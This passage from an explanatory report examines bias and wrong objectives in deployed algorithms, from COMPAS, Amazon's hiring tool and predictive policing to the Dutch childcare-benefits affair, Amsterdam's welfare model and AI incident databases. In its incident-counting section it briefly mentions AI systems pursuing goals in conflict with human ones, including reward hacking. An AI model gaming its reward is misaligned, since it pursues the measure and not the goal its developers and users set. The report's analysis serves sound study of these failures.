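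How officers use a match also matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken match. One of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, was eight months pregnant when police held her for 11 hours over a carjacking, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Either a perfect matcher or an officer who compared the footage with Woodruff would have prevented her arrest.

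### Amazon's hiring tool

In 2014 Amazon set up a team to build software that would score job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, describes the project for Reuters, based on accounts from five people familiar with it. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men.

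By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs weren't neutral between men and women. The software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral to particular words, but this didn't guarantee that they wouldn't discriminate in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but didn't dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

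Dastin doesn't report what the models were trained to predict, though people often cite this as a case of biased labels. The answer to the full-achievement test depends on what that target was.

Suppose the target was whether Amazon had hired the applicant. If managers had hired 50 of every 100 qualified men but only 30 of every 100 equally qualified women, a perfect predictor would give those women lower scores, and the objective would be wrong for a company that wanted the best engineers. Suppose instead that the target was a fair measure of how well people did the job. A perfect predictor would then give equally good men and women equal scores, so the penalty for the word "women's" would be an error, perhaps caused by training data that included too few women.

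Rachel Goodman, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gives an explanation closer to a wrong target. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, she argues that software that looks for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, both of which prejudice can affect. Amazon's tool therefore probably had the wrong target, but this evidence does not establish that it did.

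Amazon's tool had another fault that a better target might not have fixed. It often recommended unqualified people of either sex for all kinds of jobs, and by the end its results were almost random. The tool may have suffered from a biased target, unbalanced data and weak models all at once.

### Arrests that produce more arrests

Predictive policing software uses past records to forecast where police will be needed. In the two districts described at the beginning, burglary is equally common, but police patrol the second twice as heavily. Suppose the first district has 10 patrols and the second has 20, and each patrol makes two burglary arrests a year.

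If the software forecasts next year's arrests from this year's, and the police allocate patrols in proportion to the forecast, each district's share of patrols and arrests stays the same. The forecast is exactly right every year, partly because the police have acted on it. No one could learn from the arrest records that burglary is equally common in both districts.

The gap grows if the police concentrate on what looks like the worse district. Suppose they move three patrols there each year:

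| Year | Patrols, first and second district | Arrests, first and second district | Second district's share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 and 20 | 20 and 40 | 67% |
| 2 | 7 and 23 | 14 and 46 | 77% |
| 3 | 4 and 26 | 8 and 52 | 87% |

Each district still has 100 burglaries. But anyone reading the arrest figures would think that burglary was falling in the first district and rising in the second, and would see a reason to move more patrols.

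Kristian Lum and William Isaac looked for this pattern in real data in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They ran a published policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and compared the results with drug use estimated from a health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but the algorithm would have sent police mainly to areas that already dominated the police records. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was a simulation, so it doesn't measure what happened in Oakland.

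A perfect forecast of arrests would have the same effect, so the system fails the full-achievement test. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, similarly warn that a more accurate model won't solve many of the ethical concerns about predictive policing. The same forecast could be fine for another purpose, such as helping a court decide how many clerks it needs next year. The problem is using arrests as a proxy for crime and then letting the forecast determine where the police make arrests.

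The police could break this loop by forecasting burglaries that victims report, as long as victims report them equally often in both districts. They could also keep the old target but stop using it to allocate patrols. Changing either the objective or the deployment would work because the harm here occurs only when both are faulty. LaCroix adds that the communities most affected have the least access to correcting the model's behaviour, so the loop may continue for a long time.

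### Language models that read résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess applicants without training a model on their own hiring records. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for bias in this task. They had the models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, and randomly assigned the applicants' apparent sex and race. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower scores. At a given cut-off score, the differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

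In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks made the setting more realistic by adding details such as the company's name, a description of its culture, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black over white candidates and women over men. Written instructions to avoid bias had worked in simpler tests but failed here.

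The two experiments got conflicting results for Black men, and they used different models and tasks, so neither shows which way language models are biased in general. Developers have also since replaced the models tested. Both experiments used random assignment. If the only systematic difference between two sets of résumés is the sex or race they suggest, a perfect judge of qualifications would give both sets the same average score. The bias is therefore a failure to achieve the objective in the employer's instruction.

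Karvonen and Marks provide further evidence that the fault lay in what the models had learned. They found directions in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, and neutralised them while the models ran. The gap usually fell below 1%, and always below 2.5%, without any change to the employer's task.

The training objectives are harder to judge. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and a perfect predictor would reproduce whatever prejudices the text contains. Later training rewards answers that people or other models prefer, which could introduce a bias in either direction. A developer who wants a fair assessor might reasonably call either objective misspecified. But neither experiment varied the training, so we can't tell which stage produced the bias.

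### Where the fault enters

Harini Suresh and John Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (2021), distinguish seven sources of harm by the stage at which they arise. The cases fit as follows:

| Source | What goes wrong | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data accurately reflect an unjust world | Amazon's tool, if it learned from past hiring decisions |
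| Representation | The data contain too few people of some kind | Face analysis, probably |
| Measurement | A proxy is less accurate for some groups | Cost as a proxy for need; arrests as a proxy for crime |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that need different ones | None of the four clearly |
| Learning | Choices in training widen a gap | Face analysis, if training favoured the average |
| Evaluation | The test data don't resemble the people the system will serve | Face collections with mostly lighter-skinned people |
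| Deployment | People use a system for something it doesn't suit | Arrest forecasts that decide where patrols go |

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had proposed a simpler division in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). Pre-existing bias comes from society and its institutions, and it accounts for much of what went wrong with the health-care score, the arrest records and probably the hiring tool. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, such as a camera that exposes dark skin badly. Emergent bias appears only once people use a system, as in the policing loop and the invented benefits office's model, which went wrong only after the claim form changed.

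Neither scheme was designed to identify misspecified objectives, and their categories don't correspond exactly to the results of the full-achievement test. Measurement bias, for example, can occur with a wrong objective or a sound one. In the health-care score, the faulty proxy was the target, so even perfect prediction left the harm in place. In the benefits office, the objective was sound, and the faulty proxy, the gap between two earnings figures, was only an input. With historical bias, the objective is wrong if past prejudice has shaped the target, as it would in a model that predicts hiring decisions, but better data may be enough if prejudice has only left some groups with thinner records.

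A biased system therefore has the wrong objective when its target already contains the disadvantage. That was true of the health-care score and the arrest forecasts, and probably of Amazon's tool. The face products had a target that would have treated everybody equally but failed to meet it, most likely because of their data. The British police made a deployment decision when they chose a less accurate system, and no retraining would have prevented that choice.

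Before training a model, developers can check for a wrong target by comparing its values across groups of people who are equal in the respect that matters. In the hospital's records, that comparison showed the $1,801 difference in cost between equally ill Black and white patients. The researchers could make it only because they had a separate measure of illness. Police departments rarely have as good a measure of unreported crime.

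## What if fairness cannot be fully specified, or the owner does not want it?

The health-care score had a clear remedy because people could agree that fair treatment meant giving equally ill patients equal scores. If two reasonable standards of fairness conflict, no objective can satisfy both. A better objective also doesn't help if the system's owner doesn't want to adopt it.

### The COMPAS dispute

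In Broward County, Florida, most people entering jail answer a questionnaire, and a program called COMPAS uses the answers to score their risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its journalists matched scores from 2013 and 2014 with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and a score of 5 or more as higher risk:

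| Outcome and rating | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk (the false positive rate). Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk (the false negative rate). Both differences disadvantaged Black defendants.

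Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, defended it by citing its predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. This was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a judge could read the rating in much the same way for both groups. ProPublica replied that this measure reflected the view of the software's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants the software had wrongly classified as future criminals.

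Both sides could cite the same table. A judge who knows the rating wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting a bad rating anyway.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found an error in the data behind the table. The journalists had assembled the data in a way that raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the gap that ProPublica complained about remains.

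### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's standard made a gap in error rates unavoidable. Take a group of $N$ people, of whom a share $p$ will reoffend. This share is the group's base rate. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the predictive value. The tool correctly flags everyone who will reoffend except those it misses:

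$$\text{correct flags} = pN(1 - \text{FNR})$$

If 80% of flags are correct, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. In general, each correct flag comes with $(1 - \text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, so

$$\text{wrong flags} = pN(1 - \text{FNR}) \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

The false positive rate is the number of wrong flags divided by the $(1-p)N$ people who won't reoffend. The $N$ cancels, leaving

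$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1 - \text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1 - \text{FNR})$$

Suppose a tool has a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With 1,000 people in each group, the results are:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
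| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. The developer could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 120 more people in the second group, but then only half of the flags in that group would be correct. Or the developer could cut the wrong flags in the first group from 100 to 25. To keep the predictive value at 0.8, the tool could then correctly flag only 100 people in that group, and would miss 400 of the 500 who will reoffend.

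In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had the same predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the formula would give a false positive rate of 27% for white defendants and 45% for Black defendants. The difference in base rates is therefore enough to produce most of the observed gap. Some critics objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for higher risk too low, but Chouldechova also found a large gap at the higher cut-off they preferred.

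Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions. First, the scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend in either group. Second, people who won't reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. Third, people who will reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

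A set of scores can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. With equal base rates, a developer could give everybody the base rate as their score, though this would not help a judge tell defendants apart. Scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if their predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorem applies however people produce the scores, so a judge who estimated risks without software would face the same conflict.

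### Values, accuracy or both

If COMPAS had correctly predicted who would be arrested again, it would have produced no false positives, so there would have been no gap in them. By the full-achievement test, the gap therefore came from inaccuracy rather than a wrong objective. Given two defendants, COMPAS correctly ranked which was more likely to reoffend about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

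Better prediction reduces the conflict. If the tool in the example had a predictive value of 0.95 and a false negative rate of 0.05, the false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to 5% and 1.25%. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but harmless people in the first group would still be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. When the two groups have equal predictive values and false negative rates, this ratio depends only on their base rates, so it stays at four until the errors disappear.

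Errors in risk scores are unlikely to disappear, because a defendant's future depends partly on events and decisions that haven't happened yet. As long as a court uses imperfect scores, somebody has to decide who bears the errors. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the right choice depends on what the court does with the score. Suppose a court gave an extra year in prison to everyone rated higher risk. With ProPublica's error rates, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants. If the court instead used the score to offer help, white defendants who went on to reoffend would miss out most often, because the tool failed to flag them more often.

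So the COMPAS dispute is about both accuracy and values. Inaccuracy produces wrong ratings, and a choice of values determines how those errors are distributed among defendants.

Even if the score predicted perfectly, one objection would remain, because it predicted new arrests rather than new crimes. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, even a perfectly accurate score would repeat that disadvantage, as the arrest forecasts did. Some of the difference in base rates may also come from policing.

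### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

Northpointe and ProPublica both wanted a score that treated people fairly. In the Netherlands, the strictness that ruined families was largely deliberate.

The Dutch tax office runs a childcare allowance that pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and parents have to show that they paid the rest. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to estimate, from dozens of indicators, which applications were likely to contain errors, and each month staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, one indicator from March 2016 at the latest until October 2018 was whether the applicant was Dutch. The tax office had included this indicator because of what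 staff had found in earlier checks. In combination with other indicators, not being Dutch could raise the risk score.

Nationality has some bearing on the allowance because foreign nationals qualify only if they live in the country legally. EU citizens must register with a Dutch municipality, and others must hold a valid residence permit. But the model could have used those conditions directly. Not being Dutch didn't determine whether somebody qualified, so the authority found that the indicator discriminated without an objective justification. Staff also used nationality outside the model. In 2014, after one suspicion of fraud, they pulled the records of every Ghanaian citizen who had applied for an allowance since the start of 2013. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* describes the treatment of nationality in the affair as both racial profiling and discrimination.

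For many families the worst harm came after the check. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) describes an "all or nothing" rule. The Dutch parliament had requested the opinion from the Commission, which is the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Under the rule, parents who could not prove part of their own contribution had to repay the whole year's allowance. A hypothetical family that received €10,000 and lacked receipts for €500 would owe all €10,000. Demands could go back five years, and in some real cases a single year's allowance was about €30,000.

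Between 2012 and 2019, the tax office judged some 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence. A later review found that 94% of these judgements were unjustified because the tax office lacked clear evidence of malice or gross negligence, hadn't properly recorded its reasons, or hadn't told the parents what they were. Some of these parents may still have made mistakes.

The model can't account for all of this. At 100 applications a month, it would have selected at most 8,400 between 2013 and 2019, so many of these people probably came under suspicion in other ways. A special team investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, assuming that 80% of recipients were "bad" and 20% were "good". In its best-known case, the team found no fraud.

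A perfect model would not have prevented the harm either. If it had identified every incorrect application and no others, it would have spared honest parents a needless check, whatever their nationality. But it would also have found every family with a few missing receipts, and each of them would have owed the full amount. The tax office's policy for handling errors was unreasonable, even though the model's stated objective of finding them was reasonable.

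Several institutions could have stopped it. Parliament passed the law in 2005 without a workable exception for hardship, although the Council of State, its legal adviser, had warned against this. In 2009 a government lawyer advised the tax office to assess each case individually, but the office kept to its strict reading of the law. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the tax office appealed and the highest administrative court sided with it until October 2019. In 2017 the head of the tax administration wrongly told the data protection authority that nationality played no part in selecting applicants for extra checks, and nobody corrected this until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

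The tax office chose its strict approach and defended it in court for years. But ministers seem not to have known how much damage it was doing, and the finance ministry later said it should never have used nationality as it did. So the owner wanted strictness, but the evidence doesn't establish that it wanted discrimination.

The problem continued after the affair. In its annual report for 2023, the authority complained that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

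### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam wanted fairness and spent years trying to build it into Smart Check, a model for screening new welfare applications. City staff checked applications for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find more of the applications that should fail. It used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background. The city let outside journalists test the model, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results.

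The first version of the model produced these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but it disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the share of flags that were wrong. The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of all applicants, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong, which it considered too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

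To close the gap, the city reweighted the past cases in the training data. Among people whom staff had marked as worth investigating, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to the rest. Among people whom staff had cleared, it did the opposite. This removed most of the difference by nationality on the chosen measure. But the difference by nationality in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants also grew.

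Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, but the theorems only rule out equality on every measure at once. They don't imply that every improvement on one measure must make another worse. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, as in the invented example with a predictive value of 0.95.

Before the pilot, the City of Amsterdam wrote in the national register of algorithms that its model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and judged applications better than staff did. The city used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original problem. It mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The city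 shelved the project that November.

The model failed on the fairness measure the city had chosen, so the conflict between measures doesn't explain this result. One likely cause of the extra investigations is the training data. Staff had marked more than half of the past cases in the data as worth investigating, but in ordinary practice they flagged only about 7% of recipients, so a model trained on it would flag too many people. Raising the score needed for a flag could have corrected that, but nobody has a clear explanation for the reversed bias. The journalists had to rely on results the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier figures.

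Amsterdam therefore wanted fairness and had a written standard for it, but its model was not accurate enough to meet that standard on new applicants. By contrast, a more accurate model would have helped the Dutch tax office carry out a harmful policy more effectively.

### Judging the whole decision system

Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung (2020), in *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems*, argue that we should judge whole decision systems for fairness, including the people and rules around a model. In their view, even a perfectly fair model doesn't guarantee a fair system.

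In one of their examples, a team built a model to help child-welfare staff spot high-risk cases. The model was more accurate than existing practice, but staff overrode it more often than was justified, so it didn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Their other example is the feedback loop in predictive policing, where auditing the algorithm alone would miss the earlier decisions about whom to watch.

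A gap between groups can also arise after the model has flagged people. Suppose a benefits office uses a model that wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 honest claimants, both among those who speak Dutch well and among those who don't. The office then sends each of them a complicated letter in Dutch and stops the payments of anyone who doesn't reply within two weeks. If 45 of the 50 fluent speakers reply in time, but only 25 of the other 50 do, then 5 people in the first group and 25 in the second lose their benefits. The model has the same false positive rate for both groups, so fixing the letter would be more direct than changing the model.

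Osoba and colleagues recommend mapping the chain of decisions. In criminal justice, risk scores can influence release before trial, sentencing, rehabilitation and parole, and each step affects the people who reach the next. For the childcare allowance, the chain would run from the risk score to the manual check, the demand for repayment, the complaint and the court. The map shows where to intervene besides the model. A proper hardship clause would have protected families from ruinous demands even with the same risk model. Good oversight and compensation can also make an imperfect model tolerable.

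The approach is hard to put into practice because no one team controls a chain that runs through a parliament, a tax office and a court, whereas an engineer can calculate a model's error rates in an afternoon. Osoba and colleagues admit that researchers doing this kind of work, including themselves, often go back to using the map to choose individual algorithms to audit. They still consider such audits useful, as long as people don't assume that a fair model makes the whole system fair.

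### Whose values did the system violate?

One reply is that all these cases are still misalignment, because a system can serve its owner perfectly and still depart from the values of society. Osoba and colleagues describe value alignment as designing systems that achieve their objectives "while remaining aligned with the broader values of society". The Dutch tax office may have got the strictness it wanted, but its system departed from public values such as equal treatment and penalties proportionate to the mistake.

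But somebody has to determine what the public's values are. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that a criminal ring had been bringing people into the country to claim benefits and then leave. The Venice Commission reports that the tax office adopted its harsh methods under pressure from public opinion and politicians. If the standard is public opinion at the time, the tax office may have come close to meeting it.

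The law is a more stable standard. A general rule of Dutch administrative law already prohibited decisions whose harm to the people affected was out of proportion to their purpose, and the country had ratified a treaty banning discrimination by public authorities. By those standards the system was wrong from the start, whatever voters wanted in 2013. But the highest administrative court did not accept until October 2019 that the rule on proportion applied to the childcare allowance.

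A general rule of equal treatment helps less with COMPAS, because both sides of the dispute could claim to follow it. Osoba and colleagues note that people affected by a system may disagree about which value should control it. A judge may want a rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants protection from being wrongly rated high risk. A potential victim has more reason to worry about defendants who are rated low risk and then reoffend. No score can treat both groups equally by all three standards unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

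## What do incident databases record, and where do the three kinds of failure appear?

Crash investigators, researchers or journalists spent months on each of the failures described so far, so these cases are unusually well documented. We can learn from them how AI systems fail, but not how often. Measuring how common accidents, bias and misspecified objectives are would require a large number of cases recorded in the same way. Several organisations collect incidents on that scale, mostly from news reports.

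### Four collections and their totals

The AI Incident Database depends on people who send in news articles, court filings and other reports. Its editors check these and group the ones about the same event into a single incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, most of them from 123 named contributors.

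The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is mostly automated. It takes clusters of articles from Event Registry, a news-tracking service, and uses language models to classify them as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.

The AIAAIC repository covers "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and "causes or potentially causes harm". The repository can also list a system because of a public dispute over it.

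The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify records from the AI Incident Database and collects none itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified records. The June totals below come from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who copied two of the collections for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. The November total comes from the OECD's website.

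| Collection | Who or what selects the entries | Latest total |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors and editors | 1,505 incidents on 17 June 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | About 19,051 incidents and hazards in mid-November 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Contributors and editors | 2,249 records on 17 June 2026 |
| MIT tracker | Uses the AI Incident Database | 1,600 incidents, undated |

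Earlier in 2026, Mengesha and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database, which had 1,460 entries, with the OECD's monitor, which had 14,530. Hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's entries. Without them, the monitor still had more than six times as many entries as the database.

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each collection separates one event from the next. The OECD's software groups articles within a moving four-day window, so a newspaper article that returns to a story a week later may count as a second incident. The software also includes articles that discuss a danger in general without describing a particular event.

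Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for US cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage it. For 2025, the OECD's monitor returned 77 matches, but only three separate cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, six of which were individual cases. The comparison is rough because the two searches used different filters, but the OECD's monitor had fewer distinct cases despite being the larger collection.

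The smaller collections also miss many incidents. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in the AIAAIC repository and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with only six in both.

An incident also needn't be a failure of the system. In September 2026, the AI Incident Database's newest entries included one about a police officer who had used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman, and one about a man arrested for making sexual images of a former neighbour without her consent. In both cases the software did what its user wanted. Another new entry did involve a system failure, an AI note-taker that had falsely added psychedelic mushroom use to a patient's medical record. The OECD's monitor has classed the replacement of workers by AI as an incident because people lost their jobs, though the system may have done what the employer wanted.

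### One arrest under several taxonomies

Besides the three classes of accident described earlier, CSET has a taxonomy of harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements this taxonomy requires for an event to count as AI harm: a harmed entity, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. Coders then record whether the harm was tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, and whether it has already happened or may happen later. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had CSET labels at that time.

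The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers technical causes. Annotators label what a system was for, how it worked and what went wrong inside it. Each label is either "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable), according to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page.

In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate GMF, which they developed, on incident 72. In that incident, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them".

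The goal is easy to label, because it would be clear from any news report that the software was translating. To label the method and causes, the coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal and draws on expert knowledge of how such systems usually work and fail. Here the coder infers that the method was a neural network and that the causes were limited training data and "distributional bias", roughly a skew in the data. According to the news report, Arabic has many dialects and is hard to translate, but the passages that Pittaras and McGregor cite don't describe the data Facebook had used.

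This is a sensible way to work with reports that give little detail, but it makes the labels depend on each other. If the first coders guess that translation errors come from scarce data, later coders will see that guess when they look up similar incidents and may repeat it. Ten incidents with the same label are then weaker evidence than ten separate investigations.

Like the benefits case, the arrest fits several classes in MIT's domain taxonomy. It is a system failure and arguably also "false or misleading information". It counts as discrimination too if the software translated Arabic worse than other languages. The tracker allows one domain per incident, so the coder has to choose which of the three to count it under.

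The full-achievement test gives a clearer result. The software's objective was not at fault, because a perfect translation would have given the police no reason to arrest the man. An officer who read Arabic could presumably also have prevented the arrest.

Sidhu and colleagues accept the variety of taxonomies, because people use a taxonomy of causes and a taxonomy of harms to answer different questions. They worry more about conflicting definitions, which can determine what a company must report by law. They also note that nobody has applied any of the taxonomies hosted by the AI Incident Database to all of its incidents. The MIT tracker is an attempt to do so with a language model.

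### The split between misuse, system failures and discrimination

In a version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* with about 1,200 incidents, malicious actors accounted for 35% and system failures for 22%. Malicious actors are still the most common domain on the initiative's current pages, followed by system failures and then discrimination and toxicity.

An older count on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, covering 869 incidents, had a different order:

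| Domain | Older count, 869 incidents | Later count, about 1,200 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 270 (31%) | 22% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 200 (23%) | Less than 22% |
| Malicious actors | 157 (18%) | 426 (35%) |

The share of system failures fell, but their number hardly changed (22% of 1,200 is about 265) while misuse grew. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 misuse incidents. Some of the shift may also come from reclassification, since we would expect a growing database to gain at least a few system failures.

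These domains don't match the three kinds of failure discussed here. The discrimination and toxicity domain includes incidents in which chatbots expose people to abuse or dangerous advice. In the older count, these made up 56 of the domain's 200 incidents. The other 144, or 17% of all incidents, concerned unfair treatment or unequal performance.

Accidents are spread across the domains, and the nearest measure of them is intent. Coders marked 58% of the older incidents as unintentional, and roughly half of those in the later version. The unintentional incidents will include many that count as bias, because few developers set out to discriminate.

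Misspecified objectives are the hardest to find, because the tracker has no total for them. Of the 270 system failures, 252 were cases of poor capability or robustness. The other 18 cover everything else in the domain, including AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the category where MIT puts reward hacking. That category accounts for at most 2% of incidents, but wrong objectives may cause more, because some of those incidents would be classified elsewhere. The health-care score, which plainly had a wrong objective, would go under discrimination because of whom it harmed. An app that maximised viewing time and so showed children violent videos could go under toxic content.

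Another obstacle is deciding what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list counting the harm from one model across many people or deployments as an open problem. The Tempe crash, which killed one person, is one incident, but a risk score used across the country that fails to flag thousands of sick patients may also count as one. Incident counts can therefore understate the harm from bias relative to crashes.

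### How well coders agree

For its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify the same ten incidents independently. It measured their agreement on ordered ratings with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm, which is only "fair" by a common scale, and 0.56, or "moderate", on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act.

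The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus, and the researchers compared eight language models with it. Several models matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on severity, domain and cause. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than expected by chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five taxonomies. However, they had developed the clarifications on the same ten incidents. With so few incidents, reclassifying one can also change an agreement rate by ten percentage points.

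The human level is also an easy target. Suppose two reviewers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

If the reviewers' discussion then always leads to the right answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will agree with their consensus in 80% of cases. The model appears to beat the human level of 68%, though it is no more accurate than either reviewer. So matching the human level doesn't show that a model classifies incidents as well as a person.

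People can agree much better than this if the categories are concrete and the coders know them well. In a study by Wang and colleagues, two researchers coded 139 incidents for how people and AI agents failed to work together, and their kappas for the types of failure ranged from 0.74 to 0.93. The two had first revised the definitions over more than sixteen rounds, so outsiders using the same definitions might agree less. Even perfect agreement would mean only that coders read a news report the same way, and the report could still be wrong about the cause.

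### How rarely a report reveals the cause

Pittaras and McGregor write that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of AI incidents. When experts had applied GMF to about the first 12% of the database, about half of their labels were "known" and half only "potential". Generalisation failure, where a system performs badly on cases unlike those it learned from, was the most frequent known technical cause on the database's GMF page, with 68 incidents. A wrong objective was not among the five most frequent known causes, which may reflect what reporters can see from outside as much as what went wrong.

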